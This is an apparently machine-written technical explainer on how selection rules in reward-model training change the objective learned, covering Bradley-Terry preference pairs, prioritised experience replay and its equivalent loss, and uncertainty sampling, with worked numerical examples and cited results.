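# How selective sampling during training changes the objective a reward model learns

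## How a reward model is trained and where selection enters

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Developers build reward models because nobody can fully describe what makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Developers collect these judgements from people or from another AI system, fit the reward model to them, and then train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

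The judgements are rarely a simple random sample. A person or a program decides which examples to label, train on now, postpone or drop, often using the reward model's own scores. Any procedure for making these decisions is a selection rule. Selection reduces annotation costs and computing time, but it can change which function the training fits.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

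A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer cites Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The annotator rejects the other answer, which mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff".

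On most pairs annotators would disagree to some extent, so the usual approach treats the label as random. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that for answers A and B to a prompt x

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B) and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Here r is the score, d is the reward gap, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5. If 80% of judges prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1. Since σ(d) equals 0.8 when e^d equals 4, the correct gap is ln 4, about 1.39.

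Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded labels probable. The loss on one pair is −ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer). Suppose 80% of the labels on a pair favour answer A over answer B, and let d be A's score minus B's. At d = 1.39, the loss is 0.22 for a label favouring A and 1.61 for a label favouring B, which gives a weighted average of 0.50. The average is 0.69 at d = 0 and 0.65 at d = 3. Its slope is σ(d) − 0.8, which is zero only at d = 1.39, so the average loss is lowest there.

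Every label for A pushes the gap up, however large it already is, and every label for B pushes it down. At a gap of 1.39, an A label pushes with strength 0.2 and a B label with strength 0.8, and the pushes cancel because A labels are four times as common. The gap settles at 1.39 only if both kinds of label reach the training set in their true proportions.

In practice most pairs get very few labels. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. By contrast, they cite a public leaderboard with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. A reward model therefore cannot estimate each answer's score separately and has to rely on features that answers share. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and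 training becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Because all pairs share the same parameters, fitting one kind of pair changes the scores of answers in other pairs.

The Bradley-Terry formula may also be wrong. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that every answer has a fixed true utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call the model correctly specified when the true preference probabilities follow the formula. The model is misspecified when no reward function in the model class reproduces those probabilities, either because the formula fails or because the network cannot express the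 required scores.

### Why the size of a gap matters

Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores, because adding 10 to every answer's score on one prompt leaves every gap on that prompt unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy.

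Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for a developer who samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is not enough for the usual form of policy training, which maximises the expected score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting model. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

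(probability under the starting model) × e^(score / β).

The reward gap between two answers determines how far the odds between them shift. With β = 1, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of A over B by 4. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 4^10, or about a million. If a selection rule had shrunk the gap to 1.0, the answers would stay in the same order, but the multiplier at β = 0.1 would be only about 22,000. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses this sensitivity deliberately, transforming the scores so that improving an already good answer adds less and less reward.

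Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, fits the policy to the preference pairs without training a separate reward model. It uses the same log loss but replaces each response's score with β times the log ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. A selection rule therefore affects this loss in much the same way.

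### The intended objective and what training follows

The target distribution is the distribution of prompts and pairs on which the reward model is meant to be accurate. The intended objective is the average loss over it:

L(θ) = Σ p(z) ℓ(z; θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, z for a labelled pair, p(z) for its probability under the target distribution and ℓ for the log loss.

Someone has to choose p, and the choice is not obvious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains models for social chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It says the curated data should ideally represent the target distribution of user traffic proportionally, but the pipeline also requires at least 10% of samples to be opening turns and limits any one character to 3% of conversations, however popular. The target therefore reflects partly the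 actual traffic and partly a decision about what the traffic should have been. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies how to remove surface biases from reward models. Its underlying distribution is in practice whatever process produced one public preference dataset, so the target includes the effects of any earlier selection in that dataset.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, draws a small batch of pairs, computes the gradient of their loss, and moves the parameters a short step against it. If pair z comes up with probability q(z), the average step follows

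Σ q(z) ∇ℓ(z; θ).

The target probabilities p do not appear in this expression. When q is fixed, the expression is the gradient of the loss averaged over q. This average loss is the effective objective, the function that training descends. When q depends on the model's current scores, it changes as the parameters change, and the average step need not be the gradient of any function.

An importance weight corrects the mismatch between the target distribution p and the sampling distribution q by multiplying the loss on each pair z by p(z)/q(z), so that over-sampled pairs count for less and under-sampled pairs for more. In *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training*, Kutsuna (2025) proves that when the target is uniform over the training set, the weighted gradient equals the original gradient on average for any nonzero sampling probabilities. Uneven sampling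 is attractive in that setting because it can reduce noise in the gradient without changing the objective. Kutsuna contrasts it with curriculum learning, which shows easy examples before harder ones and does not use weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose, for example, that every pair compares a short answer with a long one, and that the target distribution is 90% everyday questions and 10% technical ones. On everyday questions, 80% of judges prefer the short answer, compared with 30% on technical questions. Suppose also that the reward model is deliberately crude, with one adjustable number, the difference in reward between the short answer and the long one.

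| Training data | Share of labels for the short answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Target mix, 90% everyday and 10% technical | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Selected mix, half and half | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Selected mix with weights 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

The weights are 0.9/0.5 for everyday pairs and 0.1/0.5 for technical ones. Given enough data, a reward model that could distinguish the two kinds of question would fit gaps of 1.39 and −0.85 under either mix, and would not need the weights. The crude model is misspecified, so its fit depends on the mix.

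Rafailov and colleagues use "importance weight" in a looser sense that can mislead. The "per-example importance weight" in their gradient is larger for pairs the model orders wrongly. This weight is the derivative of the log loss, which was 0.2 and 0.8 in the earlier example. It is part of the intended objective and does not correct for the sampling.

### Four points at which selection enters

Selection starts with the choice of which answers to generate, before any annotator sees a pair. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal and nothing about subtle truthfulness, while pairs that are too similar bring noisy and expensive labels. Nie and colleagues draw alternative answers from a pool of language models or produce them by rewriting, then filter the pairs on differences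 in length and emoji count so that the reward model does not learn to rely on either. Sometimes the way a pair is generated also determines its label. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes generating one answer with an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" and one without it, then preferring the answer that complies, regardless of the answers' quality in other respects.

The next step is to choose which pairs to label. In active learning, the model makes this choice. The best-known form is uncertainty sampling, which sends annotators the pairs whose outcome the model predicts with the least confidence. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate rule. It tests the current reward model on pairs that humans have verified, and for each of these it retrieves similar unverified pairs for other language models to label. It retrieves eight new pairs for a verified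 pair that the reward model gets wrong, and two for a pair where the model gives the human label a probability of 80%.

Developers then decide which labelled pairs to train on, and when. The Skywork team started with 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million. Prioritised replay, a technique from reinforcement learning, revisits the examples with the largest errors most often. Developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, as Lambert notes, so postponing a pair beyond the end of that pass excludes it.

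Finally, pairs can carry different weights in the loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the log loss by the preference strength the annotator recorded, so a pair of strength 3 counts three times as much as a pair of strength 1. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains its conventional reward models with the same loss. Weighting also matters when annotators rank several answers to one prompt, because four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, OpenAI divided the loss by the number of pairs so that long rankings would not dominate. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, keep a small, carefully chosen target set apart from the training data and adjust the weight of each training pair so that the finished reward model does well on the target set. The weighted training loss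 is explicitly a means of improving the intended objective, which is a separate function measuring performance on the target set.

Sampling a pair three times as often has the same effect on the average gradient as giving it three times the weight, so the effects of generation, selection for annotation, filtering and weighting multiply. If the generating models produce a kind of pair at half its target rate, annotators receive it at double rate, a filter keeps half of those pairs, and each has a weight of 3, then that kind of pair has 1.5 times (0.5 × 2 × 0.5 × 3) the influence it would have under the target distribution, relative to pairs that no rule affects. An importance weight that corrects only for the filter leaves the other distortions in place.

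### Scores from inputs, predictions and labels

Selection rules also differ in the information they use, and this matters more for the fitted function than the stage at which they act.

Some scores use only the inputs (the prompt and the two answers). Nie and colleagues convert prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together for similar texts, and prune near-duplicates. Such a rule changes how often a kind of pair appears, but not the proportion of its labels that favour each answer. If 80% of judges prefer A, then 80% of the remaining labels still favour A.

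Other scores use the reward model's prediction, as in uncertainty sampling and the measure of prompt difficulty in Meta's pipeline, which is based on reward scores. Selection doesn't depend on the label, so the 80% is again unchanged. But the selection rule now changes whenever the model does, and the model's blind spots affect which examples are selected next.

A score that uses the label can be the loss, the strength of the recorded preference, or the agreement between prediction and label. The Skywork pipeline uses agreement when it keeps, without further review, the pairs on which its reward model confidently sides with the recorded label. Such scores can change the proportion of labels for each response within a single pair. Suppose that, for the earlier pair with an 80% preference for A, a filter keeps every label for A but discards half of the labels for B as likely mistakes. The odds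 in the remaining data are 8 to 1, and the fitted gap is ln 8, about 2.08, instead of 1.39. Using a larger network or more data filtered in the same way does not correct this. Strength weighting can also change the gap. If the 80% prefer A slightly, at strength 1, and the 20% prefer B strongly, at strength 3, the weighted odds are 4 to 3 and the gap falls to 0.29. *HelpSteer2-Preference* defends the weighting on the ground that annotation errors are more common among slight preferences. That is a reason to trust those labels less, but a gap of 0.29 still does not match an 80% preference.

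Importance weights can correct for the filter, since giving each surviving B label a weight of 2 restores the odds of 4 to 1. But if the filter removes every B label, no B labels are left to weight, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit.

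## Replay that favours large errors, and its correction

Prioritised replay selects examples by their errors, which depend on their labels, so it can change the score a model learns even for a single answer. The mathematics of prioritised replay comes from reinforcement learning but applies to any model that learns from prediction errors, and it gives an explicit formula for the effective objective.

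### Prioritised experience replay

A program learning to play a video game produces a stream of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Experience replay stores these transitions in a buffer and trains the program's network on random batches from it, so one rare success can contribute to many updates. The network predicts the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow. Its error δ on a transition is the prediction minus a target, which is the reward just received plus the network's estimate of the rewards still to come.

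Earlier systems drew transitions uniformly. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, drew transition i with probability

P(i) = p(i)^α / Σ p(j)^α, where p(i) = |δ(i)| + ε.

At α = 0 all transitions are equally likely, and at α = 1 the probability is proportional to the priority p(i). The small constant ε keeps a transition with zero error from dropping out for good. To correct for the uneven sampling, they multiplied each update by

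w(i) = (1 / (N P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty in policy training.) At β = 1 the factor is the full importance weight, with a uniform draw from the buffer as the target. At β = 0 there is no correction.

Schaul and colleagues set α to 0.6, started β at 0.4 and raised it steadily to 1 by the end of training. They reasoned that unbiased updates matter most near convergence. Earlier, the policy, the states it visits and the targets are still changing, so they hypothesised that a small bias would do little harm. On a few Atari games, they compared full correction from the start with no correction. Full correction slowed early learning, but reduced the risk of settling too soon on a poor solution and sometimes led to better final scores. Across 57 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, prioritised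 replay with the gradual schedule raised the median score from 111% to 128%.

Delaying full correction is harder to justify for a reward model trained on a fixed set of judgements. Its labels stay the same, so the early bias is not outweighed by larger changes in the training targets. A short training run may also leave few steps to undo that bias once β reaches 1.

Full correction also has a limit, because its weights restore the buffer's distribution whether or not that is the target distribution. In another of their experiments, they removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 from a handwriting dataset and tested on a balanced set. Prioritised sampling with α = 1 and β = 0 did almost as well as uniform sampling with the rare digits weighted 100 times more heavily. The rare digits kept large errors, so prioritised sampling moved the training mix towards the test distribution,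 and full correction would have reversed that shift.

### A sampling rule is also a loss function

In *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) proved that non-uniform sampling of one loss has the same expected gradient as uniform sampling of another. Give each of N examples a priority c(i), and let λ be the mean priority. The average gradient of a loss ℓ under prioritised sampling is

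Σ [c(i) / Σ c(j)] ∇ℓ(δ(i)) = (1/N) Σ [c(i)/λ] ∇ℓ(δ(i)).

The right-hand side is an average over uniform draws, so a second loss gives the same average step under uniform sampling if its gradient on every example is c(i)/λ times the first loss's gradient.

One way to build the second loss is to multiply the first by c(i)/λ and apply a stop-gradient to that factor. The software then treats the factor as a constant when it differentiates, but recomputes it at the next step. Similarly, in sampling, the priority determines which example is drawn, and the update reduces the error on that example. The gradient does not account for how a change in the parameters would alter the priorities, so the learner is not rewarded for changing them.

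The equivalent loss for prioritised replay follows from multiplying three factors. Start with the loss |δ|^τ / τ, where τ = 2 gives squared error and τ = 1 gives absolute error. Its gradient with respect to the prediction is sign(δ)|δ|^(τ−1). If ε is negligible, sampling contributes a factor proportional to |δ|^α and the correction weight a factor proportional to |δ|^(−αβ). The product is

sign(δ) |δ|^(τ + α − αβ − 1),

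which is the gradient of |δ|^k / k with **k = τ + α − αβ**.

The remaining factors, including λ, change during training but are the same for every example, so they affect the length of the average step but not its direction. Prioritised replay therefore has a fixed effective objective, the sum of |δ|^k, even though its sampling probabilities keep changing. This depends on each priority being a power of that example's own current error.

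When several targets share one prediction, the exponent k determines which summary of them the model learns. It learns the mean when k = 2 and the median when k = 1. Values between 1 and 2 give a compromise, and values above 2 pull the prediction towards outliers. If training uses squared error with any prioritisation and less than full correction, k is above 2.

Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, proved the case τ = 2, α = 1, β = 0 for ordinary regression, where the equivalent loss is cubic. They also showed why such sampling can speed up early learning. The cubic loss has a gradient of δ² where squared error has δ, so its gradient is larger for errors above 1. The advantage fades as the fit improves, because the gradient is smaller for errors below 1.

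### Ten ratings of one answer

Suppose a developer fits a reward model to ratings by squared error. Nine annotators give an answer 0 and one gives it 10. If the model's score is s, the nine errors have size s and the tenth has size 10 − s. The slope of the effective objective is zero when 9s^(k−1) = (10 − s)^(k−1), so for k above 1

s = 10 / (1 + 9^(1/(k−1))).

| Loss | α | β | Exponent k | Learned score |
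|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, uniform sampling | 0 | any | 2 | 1.00 |
| Squared | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Squared | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.18 | 1.34 |
| Squared | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.36 | 1.66 |
| Squared | 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.02 |
| Squared | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.50 |
| Absolute | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Absolute, uniform sampling | 0 | any | 1 | 0.00 |

At a score of 2.5 with α = 1, the nine zeros have a combined error of 22.5 and the 10 has an error of 7.5. The 10 therefore makes up a quarter of the draws, although it is a tenth of the data, and the average rating in the sampled batches is 2.5. With the settings Schaul and colleagues use at the start of training, the 10 makes up about 23% of the draws at the learned score, and the weights reduce its influence to about 17%.

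The distortion can reverse a ranking. Suppose all ten annotators rate a second answer 2, and the model can score each answer separately. It learns 2 for the second answer under every setting in the table. Under uniform sampling, the first answer scores 1, so the second ranks higher. With α = 1 and no correction, the first answer scores 2.5 and ranks higher, even though nine of its ten annotators gave it the lowest possible rating.

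In the same example, the stop-gradient keeps the model from lowering its loss by changing which examples are sampled. With α = 1, the average squared error in the sampled batches is 18.75 at a score of 2.5 but only 17.1 at a score of 3.2. The higher score fits the nine zeros worse, but because their errors are larger, they are sampled more often and the 10 less often. A learner that differentiated through its own sampling probabilities would settle near 3.2. Ordinary prioritised replay stays at 2.5, so training does not minimise the loss a developer sees on sampled batches.

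The Atari results provide little evidence about cases like this one, because Schaul and colleagues clipped rewards and errors to between −1 and 1, which they suspected removed the outliers.

### Replacing the sampling with a loss

If a sampling rule amounts to a change of loss, a developer can change the loss directly and sample uniformly, though non-uniform sampling may still help reduce noise. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, among all combinations of loss and priority with the same expected gradient, the least noisy one uses absolute error and sets the priority equal to the size of the original gradient. For squared error, this means α = 1 with absolute error, as in the table. At a score of 1, half the draws are the 10, which pushes the score up by one unit, and half are zeros, which push it down by one unit. The model learns the mean without importance weights, and every step is the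 same size.

Equal steps can overshoot when errors are small, so Fujimoto and colleagues designed a smoother version called Loss-Adjusted Prioritized replay (LAP). It uses the Huber loss, which is squared for errors up to 1 and absolute beyond that, and sets the priority to the larger of |δ|^α and 1. Errors below 1 then get uniform sampling with a squared loss. Larger errors get an effective exponent of 1 + α, which never exceeds 2 for α up to 1. The matching loss for uniform sampling is the Prioritized Approximation Loss (PAL):

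(1/λ) × δ²/2 if |δ| ≤ 1, and (1/λ) × |δ|^(1+α) / (1 + α) otherwise.

LAP and PAL have the same expected gradient, so comparing them isolates the effect of the sampling itself. The first test used five robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, each controlled by the learning algorithm TD3, and averaged the scores over ten runs.

| Task | Uniform replay | Prioritised replay | LAP | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
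| HalfCheetah | 13,571 | 13,928 | 14,837 | 15,012 |
| Hopper | 3,393 | 3,276 | 3,247 | 3,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,692 | 4,719 | 5,231 | 5,219 |
| Ant | 6,470 | 6,279 | 6,913 | 6,476 |
| Humanoid | 6,438 | 5,629 | 7,856 | 8,266 |

Fujimoto and colleagues found no meaningful difference between LAP and PAL, and concluded that the improvement came from the changed gradient. On Humanoid, the hardest task, ordinary prioritised replay did worse than uniform replay, as expected with an exponent above 2. Replacing squared error with a plain Huber loss did not help either, and scored 5,039. PAL without the 1/λ factor reached 7,493, so most of the gain came from the exponent between 1 and 2.

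On ten Atari games, by contrast, LAP beat prioritised replay in nine, with a mean gain of 53% and a median gain of 25%. PAL did worse than prioritised replay in six, with a median drop of 9%. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that some of these games have long horizons or rare rewards, so the order of updates matters because information about a reward has to spread backwards through many predicted values. A reward model fitted to fixed ratings has no such chain of predictions, so this advantage of prioritised sampling has no obvious counterpart there.

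LAP and PAL remove the pull towards outliers, but a model trained with them still does not generally learn the mean. With α = 0.4, the value used for PAL in these experiments, it would learn about 0.28 for the answer with ten ratings under either method. Fujimoto and colleagues defend such compromises between mean and median as more robust when the targets are unreliable estimates. With human ratings, the compromise gives less influence to the annotator who disagreed. A developer who wants the model to learn the average rating would need α = 1, which gives exactly 1 for this answer under both methods.

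### Out-of-date priorities

The formula for k assumes that each priority reflects the current error. Recomputing every error after every step takes too much computation, so prioritised replay stores the error from the last time it drew each example. An example with a small error on its first draw may not be drawn again for a long time, even if later training has made the prediction much worse.

Old priorities can change the learned score considerably. Suppose the system recorded the errors on the ten ratings when the score was 1, and that α = 1 and β = 0. The rating of 10 then makes up half of all draws, and the score moves toward 5 until the system refreshes the errors. At 5 all ten errors are equal, so after a refresh sampling is uniform and the score returns to 1. If the system always lets the score settle before refreshing, the score alternates between 1 and 5 and never settles at 2.5.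 Real systems refresh each example's error when they draw it, which shortens the lag, but with old priorities the fixed effective objective no longer describes the training. Full importance weighting (β = 1) avoids the problem because the weights cancel the effect of the sampling probabilities, old or new, so the model learns a score of 1 in every case.

Pan and colleagues measured how much outdated priorities hurt learning in a regression task with fixed, noisy targets. The target curve oscillated quickly on one half of its range and slowly on the other. Prioritised sampling that refreshed all the errors after every update learned much better than the usual version, which refreshed only the errors for the latest batch and did worse than uniform sampling. When they cut the training set to 400 examples, the advantage of full refreshing over uniform sampling shrank, because so few points gave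 a poor estimate of where the errors were.

Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, got a different result in reinforcement learning. They trained value predictors on a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the end, and recomputed all the priorities every 10 or every 1,000 steps. Recomputing them brought no benefit with neural networks. On four standard control problems, with 100 runs each, no prioritised method consistently beat uniform replay. The targets on the chain depend on the network's own predictions, so an overestimate in one state can spread to its neighbours even when the priorities are up to date. The targets in Pan and colleagues' regression task are fixed, as ratings are when a reward model trains, so that task is the closer analogy for a reward model.

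Some remedies take less computation than refreshing every priority. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) describes Large Batch Experience Replay, in which Lahire and colleagues draw a large batch, recompute priorities only for that batch, and then select a smaller training batch from it. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, instead shrink each priority exponentially with age. They trained language and vision-language models of up to 7 billion parameters on tasks such as web search and puzzles, and found that standard prioritised replay consistently made results worse. With the age decay, scores were 46% higher than without replay on a search task and 367% higher on the puzzle game Sokoban. Part of that benefit comes from discarding behaviour that the current policy would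 no longer produce. Ratings of fixed answers do not go out of date in that way, although the model's recorded errors on them do.

### Errors that training cannot remove

Fresh priorities still leave the problem of disagreement. No single score can fit both a 0 and a 10, so prioritised replay keeps returning to the 10 however long training lasts. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, demonstrated this with five gambling options that had the same average payout but different amounts of noise. Error-based priority oversampled the noisiest options even when the estimates were already close to the true mean. Their alternative uses the priority

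½ ln(1 + E/A),

where E estimates the uncertainty that more training could remove and A the noise that it could not. They estimate E from the disagreement among ten prediction heads on one network plus the distance to the target, and A from the spread of outcomes that the heads predict on average. This priority gave a higher median score than error-based priority on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game.

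The new priority changes which examples are replayed most often, but uneven sampling can still shift the fitted value unless it is fully corrected. Better priorities may also not be enough to make prioritised replay worthwhile. Panahi and colleagues tried a less noisy priority based on the average error expected in each state. It was more robust to random rewards, but with neural networks it was generally no better than uniform replay.

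Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, address the shifted value by separating two effects of prioritised replay. Prioritised replay samples some situations more often than others, and within a situation it draws the surprising outcomes too often. Their method, SAMPLE, uses the priorities to choose a situation and then picks uniformly among the outcomes recorded for it. With ratings, the system would use the priorities to choose an answer and then draw one of its ten ratings at random. The model would learn a score of 1 for this answer, and training would still sample answers it predicts badly more often.

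In one of their tests, a safe action always gave a reward of 2, while a risky one gave 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. Prioritised replay averaged 1.59 over training, against 1.97 for both SAMPLE and uniform replay, although all three ended up choosing the safe action. When the experimenters held β at 1 throughout, the gap between prioritised replay and SAMPLE disappeared. They then added rare large penalties to five small Atari-like games without changing the average reward. SAMPLE clearly beat prioritised replay in four of them, scoring 75.6 against 19.6 in Space Invaders. Uniform replay scored 73.9 in Space Invaders and beat SAMPLE in Freeway. These results are good evidence that SAMPLE corrects the harm caused by prioritising, but much weaker evidence that prioritising is worth doing.

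Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also identify a flaw in the usual implementation of the correction. To avoid very large updates, the code divides each weight by the largest weight in its batch. That maximum varies from batch to batch, so the correction is no longer exact even at β = 1. With one example per batch, every weight becomes 1, and a reward model trained on the ten ratings with α = 1 and β = 1 would learn 2.5, the same as without correction. SAMPLE avoids this problem within each group because all the outcomes in a group share the same weight. But it needs several ratings for each answer, or a reliable way of grouping similar answers. Without either, each group contains a single example and SAMPLE is the same as ordinary prioritised replay.

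## Selecting the pairs the model is unsure about

Prioritised replay distorts a single answer's score because its priorities depend on the labels. A developer choosing which pairs to send to annotators has no labels yet, so this distortion cannot arise. Developers usually use uncertainty sampling at that stage, which favours pairs with a predicted preference near one half, on the grounds that the reward model learns little from a label it can already predict.

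Let q = σ(d) be the probability that the reward model gives to one answer of a pair, where d is the reward gap. Common uncertainty scores are the smaller of q and 1 − q (called least confidence), the entropy −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and the product q(1 − q). All three peak at q = 0.5 and fall to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. A threshold rule instead queries exactly the pairs whose predicted gap lies between −γ and γ. Always taking the most uncertain pair from a pool amounts to a threshold rule whose threshold changes during training.

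### The equivalent loss

In the simplest setting pairs arrive one at a time. The rule queries a pair with probability U, and the model takes a gradient step only if it gets a label. Averaged over the random decision to query, the step follows U∇ℓ, where ℓ is the log loss. Liu and Li (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss*, a paper they later revised, define the equivalent loss ℓ̃ as the function with this gradient:

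∇ℓ̃ = U ∇ℓ.

The effective objective is then the average of ℓ̃ over the target distribution. Fujimoto and colleagues' theorem on replay uses the same idea, but here U cannot depend on the label.

For a preference pair, U and ℓ both depend on the parameters only through the gap, so integrating the product gives the equivalent loss directly. Let s be the gap in favour of the answer that the annotator preferred, which makes the log loss ln(1 + e^(−s)). Under threshold querying the equivalent loss is

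- ln(1 + e^γ) if s ≤ −γ,
- ln(1 + e^(−s)) if −γ < s < γ,
- ln(1 + e^(−γ)) if s ≥ γ.

The effective loss matches the log loss inside the band and is flat outside it. With γ = 1.5, it stays between 0.20 and 1.70, however wrong or right the prediction is.

Querying each pair with probability q(1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives to the preferred answer, turns the log loss into a squared error on the predicted probability, which forecasters call the Brier score. The log loss has slope −(1 − q) in s. Multiplying this by q(1 − q) gives −q(1 − q)², which is the slope of ½(1 − q)².

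Liu and Li checked the theory on simulated data with four clusters and ten million observations. The boundary that uncertainty sampling learned followed the minimum of the equivalent loss, not the original loss. They also consider the case where the learner draws examples from a fixed pool in proportion to U. Sampling this way divides the average gradient by the pool's mean U, which changes the length of the step but not its direction.

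### One pair on its own

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer answer A, and let q be the probability that the model gives to A. The average slope of the equivalent loss with respect to the gap is

U × (q − p).

The factor U applies equally to labels for A and labels for B, because the rule selects pairs without using their labels. As long as U is positive, the slope is zero only at q = p. An 80% preference still leads to a gap of 1.39, and selection affects only how quickly the gap reaches that value.

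A threshold rule breaks this condition, because U is zero outside the band. Suppose 88% of annotators prefer A, so the true gap is 2.0, and the threshold is 1.5. The learned gap grows until it just passes 1.5, and then the rule stops querying the pair. Learned gaps of 1.5 and 5 both minimize the equivalent loss. The model ranks the answers correctly, but in policy training with β = 0.1, a gap that is 0.5 too small makes the odds multiplier about 150 times too small.

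Liu and Li prove that the equivalent losses for entropy, least confidence and threshold querying are classification-calibrated, meaning that a model flexible enough to reach the lowest possible average loss will predict each input's more common label. For preference pairs, such a model will put the two responses in the correct order but may not give the correct probability that one is preferred. The guarantee does not extend to models of limited capacity.

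### Two kinds of pair and one parameter

Suppose each pair has one feature x, the model predicts a reward gap of θx, and x is 1 for half the pairs and 3 for the other half. The true gaps are 0.2 and 2.0, which correspond to preferences of 55% and 88%. The model is misspecified because no single θ fits both groups: the x = 1 pairs require θ = 0.2 and the x = 3 pairs require θ = 0.67.

With uniform sampling and plenty of labels, θ settles where the pushes from the two kinds of pair cancel:

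(σ(θ) − 0.550) + 3 (σ(3θ) − 0.881) = 0.

The factor of 3 appears because a change in θ moves the gap of an x = 3 pair three times as far. The solution is θ ≈ 0.58. Selective querying multiplies each term by its own U. At θ = 0.58, q(1 − q) is 0.23 for the x = 1 pairs and 0.13 for the x = 3 pairs, so the x = 3 pairs lose influence and θ falls to about 0.54.

If the rule queries only pairs with predicted gaps below 1.5, it queries both kinds while θ is below 0.5, and the x = 3 pairs push θ up. Once θ passes 0.5, the predicted gap for x = 3 exceeds 1.5, so only the x = 1 pairs get labels, and they push θ down towards 0.2. θ therefore stays at 0.5, where the rule queries every x = 1 pair and about 38% of the x = 3 pairs.

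| Query rule | θ | Gap at x = 1 (true 0.2) | Gap at x = 3 (true 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.74 |
| In proportion to q(1 − q) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.62 |
| Predicted gap below 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The annotators' preferences do not determine the value of 0.5 for θ. Any threshold between 0.6 and 1.74 would hold θ at a third of the threshold, so a threshold of 1.2 would hold it at 0.4.

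A developer who monitors average log loss on the target distribution would probably miss the change, because the loss rises only from 0.537 under uniform sampling to 0.540 under the threshold rule. But at β = 0.1, the odds multiplier for the x = 3 pairs falls by a factor of about 11. A larger model that could fit both gaps separately would remove the distortion under the q(1 − q) rule. Under the threshold rule, its fitted gap for the x = 3 pairs would still stop at about 1.5.

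### Confidently wrong pairs

Suppose the reward model scores the worse answer 5 points above the better one. Under the log loss, each label for the better answer pushes the gap in the right direction with strength 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. A rule that queries with probability q(1 − q) selects this pair about once in every 150 times it appears, compared with once in 4 for a predicted tie, so the average push per appearance is less than 0.01. A threshold rule never selects the pair.

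The same problem shows up in the curvature of the equivalent loss, which is

U′(s) ℓ′(s) + U(s) ℓ″(s).

The term Uℓ″ comes from the log loss and is positive. The term U′ℓ′ comes from the selection and is negative when s is negative, because the query probability rises and the loss falls as s increases towards 0. For the q(1 − q) rule, the sum of the two terms is negative when the model gives the preferred answer a probability below one third, and in that range worse predictions get weaker corrections. Liu and Li show that entropy and least confidence also make the log loss non-convex in the gap.

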